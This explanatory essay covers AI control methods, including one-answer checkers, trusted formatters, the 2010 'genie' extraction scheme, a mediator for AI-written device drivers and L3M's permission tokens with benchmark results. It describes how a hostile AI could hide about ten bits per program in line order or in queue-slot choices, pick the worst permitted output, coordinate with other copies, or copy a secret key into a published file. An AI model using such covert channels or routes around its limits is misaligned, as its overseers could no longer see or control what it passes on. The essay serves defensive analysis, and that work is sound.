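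An unchecked answer can still be kept small. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) at Amazon describe an AI agent that has to act on bug reports from the public, any of which might contain hidden instructions. A second AI model with no access to anything else reads the report and answers one question about it with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The software treats every other reply as "unclear". A hostile report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent, provided the timing of the reply carries no information. They point out that the answer can still be wrong, as could Alice's unchecked bit about the two policies.

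### Ten bits in a choice of programs

A checked output can still carry a message that the checker never examines. If a specification accepts 1,024 (2^10) different programs, the producer can convey 10 bits by choosing among them.

For example, a program might contain ten pairs of neighbouring lines that work in either order, such as "set a to 0" and "set b to 0". The producer can write each pair in alphabetical order to mean 0, or in reverse to mean 1. All 1,024 versions do the same thing, and all have valid proofs. Anyone who knows this convention can read a number from 0 to 1,023 in the file. A thousand such programs could carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of English. The recipient might be another AI system or a later copy of the producer.

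The choice among accepted programs can matter even if nobody reads a message in it. Some may be slower than others, fail more easily when the hardware has a fault, or reveal secrets through their running time. A hostile producer can pick the worst program that the specification allows. In a 2010 comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), jimrandomh wrote that the checker guarantees a correct answer, so the danger is a correct answer that an enemy has optimised in every other respect.

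The number of bits measures how much freedom the producer has but not how much harm it can do, since a single bit can decide whether a valve opens.

### Taking the choice away

One remedy is a trusted formatter that puts each program into a *standard form* by renaming the variables, deleting the comments and sorting lines whose order makes no difference. All 1,024 versions would then become the same file, and the message would disappear. The consumer can also delete the proof after checking it, because the producer could hide a message there too.

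A formatter removes only the differences it recognises. It would leave a merge sort and an insertion sort as different programs, although both return the same results. No formatter can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, because no program can decide in general whether two others always behave the same way.

The consumer can also tighten the specification. A limit on running time might exclude the insertion method, and a rule against timing that depends on secret data would close another channel. But every new requirement makes the proof harder and may exclude good programs along with bad ones.

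The strictest specification accepts only one output. Suppose outputs are strings of four binary digits, and a consumer's rules accept 0110, 1011 and 1101. The consumer could ask for the first of these in numerical order, which is 0110. The producer then has to show that 0110 is acceptable and that no earlier string is. Here a checker can try all six earlier strings. For long outputs, there can be too many to try, so the producer has to prove that no earlier acceptable string exists. The colouring problem shows how large such a proof of nonexistence can be.

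The 2010 post proposed a way to avoid those proofs. It imagined a series of hostile "genies", each of which cares more about being released than about anything else. A filter asks each genie for an acceptable output of a certain kind, checks whatever it supplies, and tells the consumer only "yes" or "no". A genie that succeeds goes free, and the consumer destroys one that fails. In the four-digit example, the questions would go as follows:

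| Is there an acceptable output that begins with ... | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0? | Yes |
| 00? | No, so it begins with 01 |
| 010? | No, so it begins with 011 |
| 0110? | Yes |

The consumer ends up with 0110, and no genie chose it. For long outputs, the post described a faster method that uses random constraints, each satisfied by about half of the possible outputs. If 1,024 outputs are acceptable, ten such constraints leave about one on average. The consumer adjusts the number of constraints until it expects only one or two outputs to remain, then adds further checks to make sure that a genie has only one possible message to send. The post estimated that about 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion symbols long.

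In this scheme, only a "yes" comes with evidence. If the first genie stays silent, the consumer wrongly concludes that the output begins with 1, and the search ends at 1011 instead. The scheme relies on the threat of destruction to prevent this. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the genies might coordinate without communicating, by predicting one another's actions. paulfchristiano replied that a genie has nothing to gain by sacrificing itself for the others. After further criticism, he added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

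Even a scheme that worked would remove only the producer's influence. The post concedes that a typical solution might be disastrous. If most molecules that meet a specification for a cancer drug are also poisonous, one chosen without the producer's influence will probably be poisonous too.

### Checking effects as they happen

If a program has no proof, the consumer can still run it and check each action it attempts. The packet-filter interpreter of 1996 checked memory accesses this way, and the gatekeeper for a power grid has a monitor with a safe fallback. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a stricter version for device drivers, the programs that operate disks, network cards and other hardware. They assume that an AI model writes a new driver for each installation and that the model may be hostile. Each command has to be checked before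 it runs, because nobody can undo one that has overwritten the wrong part of a disk.

In their design the driver can only make proposals. A small trusted program called the *mediator* controls the disk:

1. The operating system asks the mediator to write eight blocks of data from memory area B to the disk, starting at block 100. The mediator passes the request to the driver.
2. The driver looks up which slots in the disk's queue are free. It receives a token that ties its plan to what it has just seen.
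3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token, which it can use only once.
4. The mediator compares the proposal with the original request. The operation, block number, length and memory area must match, and the slot must be free.
5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and records the result. Otherwise it rejects the proposal, and the disk never receives the command.

Suppose the driver proposes block 200. That is a legal block, and the data comes from the right place, so checking only permissions would let the command through. The mediator still has the original request, so it compares the two, finds that the request was for block 100, and rejects the proposal.

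The driver chooses the slot, so if 32 slots are free, each request can carry 5 bits to anyone who can see which one it used. The specification could remove that choice by requiring the lowest free slot, which would give commands a standard form. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile driver may pick the worst permitted proposal or propose nothing. The mediator can prevent wrong writes, but it cannot make the driver do its job. A proof can cover that too if the specification requires the program to finish.

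Hu and colleagues argue that a proof applies to one version of a driver and fails silently when one of its assumptions is false. The mediator stays the same when the driver changes. But it also depends on assumptions about the specification, its own code and the hardware that keeps the driver away from the rest of memory. Hu and colleagues don't claim that it leaves less to trust than a proof does. New proofs are also becoming easier to produce, while the mediator adds a delay to every command. The length of that delay is unknown, because Hu and colleagues have published a design but not built it. They suggest using proofs as well where possible, so that the mediator rarely has to reject anything.

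The method also has limits of its own. Hu and colleagues list six conditions for it:

- Each effect shows which operation it belongs to.
- The mediator can see everything that the specification refers to.
- It can group effects into operations and put them in order.
- No effect can bypass it.
- It has a complete list of the possible outcomes.
- The program asks explicitly when data has to survive a crash.

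A disk command meets the first condition because it names its operation. A mediator that saw only the changes to individual blocks would have to repeat most of the file system's work to identify the operation, since the same change to a directory might create, delete or rename a folder, or damage the disk. Advice fails the condition more completely, because a mediator can see the words of a message but has no list of what a reader might do in response. Checking at run time therefore does not help with outputs that lack a specification.

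### How much work fits inside the limits

Eisenach and colleagues built L3M, a system with related limits, and measured what AI agents can do under them. L3M is written largely in Lean and runs agents under permissions that a person grants. Each permission becomes a token that a tool must present whenever it reads a file, contacts a website or does anything else outside its own calculations. An agent can write new tools for itself, but each tool must declare the kinds of access it uses and cannot obtain access that the agent lacks.

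The agent may freely use any tool whose effects L3M can undo or whose reach a token limits in advance. A *shell* runs arbitrary commands, which L3M cannot always undo and a token cannot limit in advance, so a second AI model normally reviews each command. Eisenach and colleagues proved theorems about many of the individual checks, for example that an agent cannot give a helper more authority than the agent has. They have no theorem about the whole system, and no part of the system proves that an agent's work is correct.

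They tested the system on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. Every set-up used Claude Opus 5:

| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only undoable or limited tools | 27.0% |
| The same, without tools the agent wrote itself | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the limited tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. Counting successful attempts instead of tasks lowers that to just over half (18 against 34). The limited agents also solved fewer than half as many tasks as Claude Code. Part of that gap is not due to the limits on tools, because L3M solved fewer tasks than Claude Code even with a shell, and its developers have not yet tuned it. The benefit from self-written tools was one task out of 37, too little to draw a conclusion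 from.

Review by a second model did not significantly change the success rate, but it nearly doubled the number of model calls. About 2.4 per cent of the reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra precaution and rely on the tokens to set the limits.

The agent can still choose how to act within those limits. If it may read a secret key and publish files, it can copy the key into a file and publish that file, because the tokens permit both steps.
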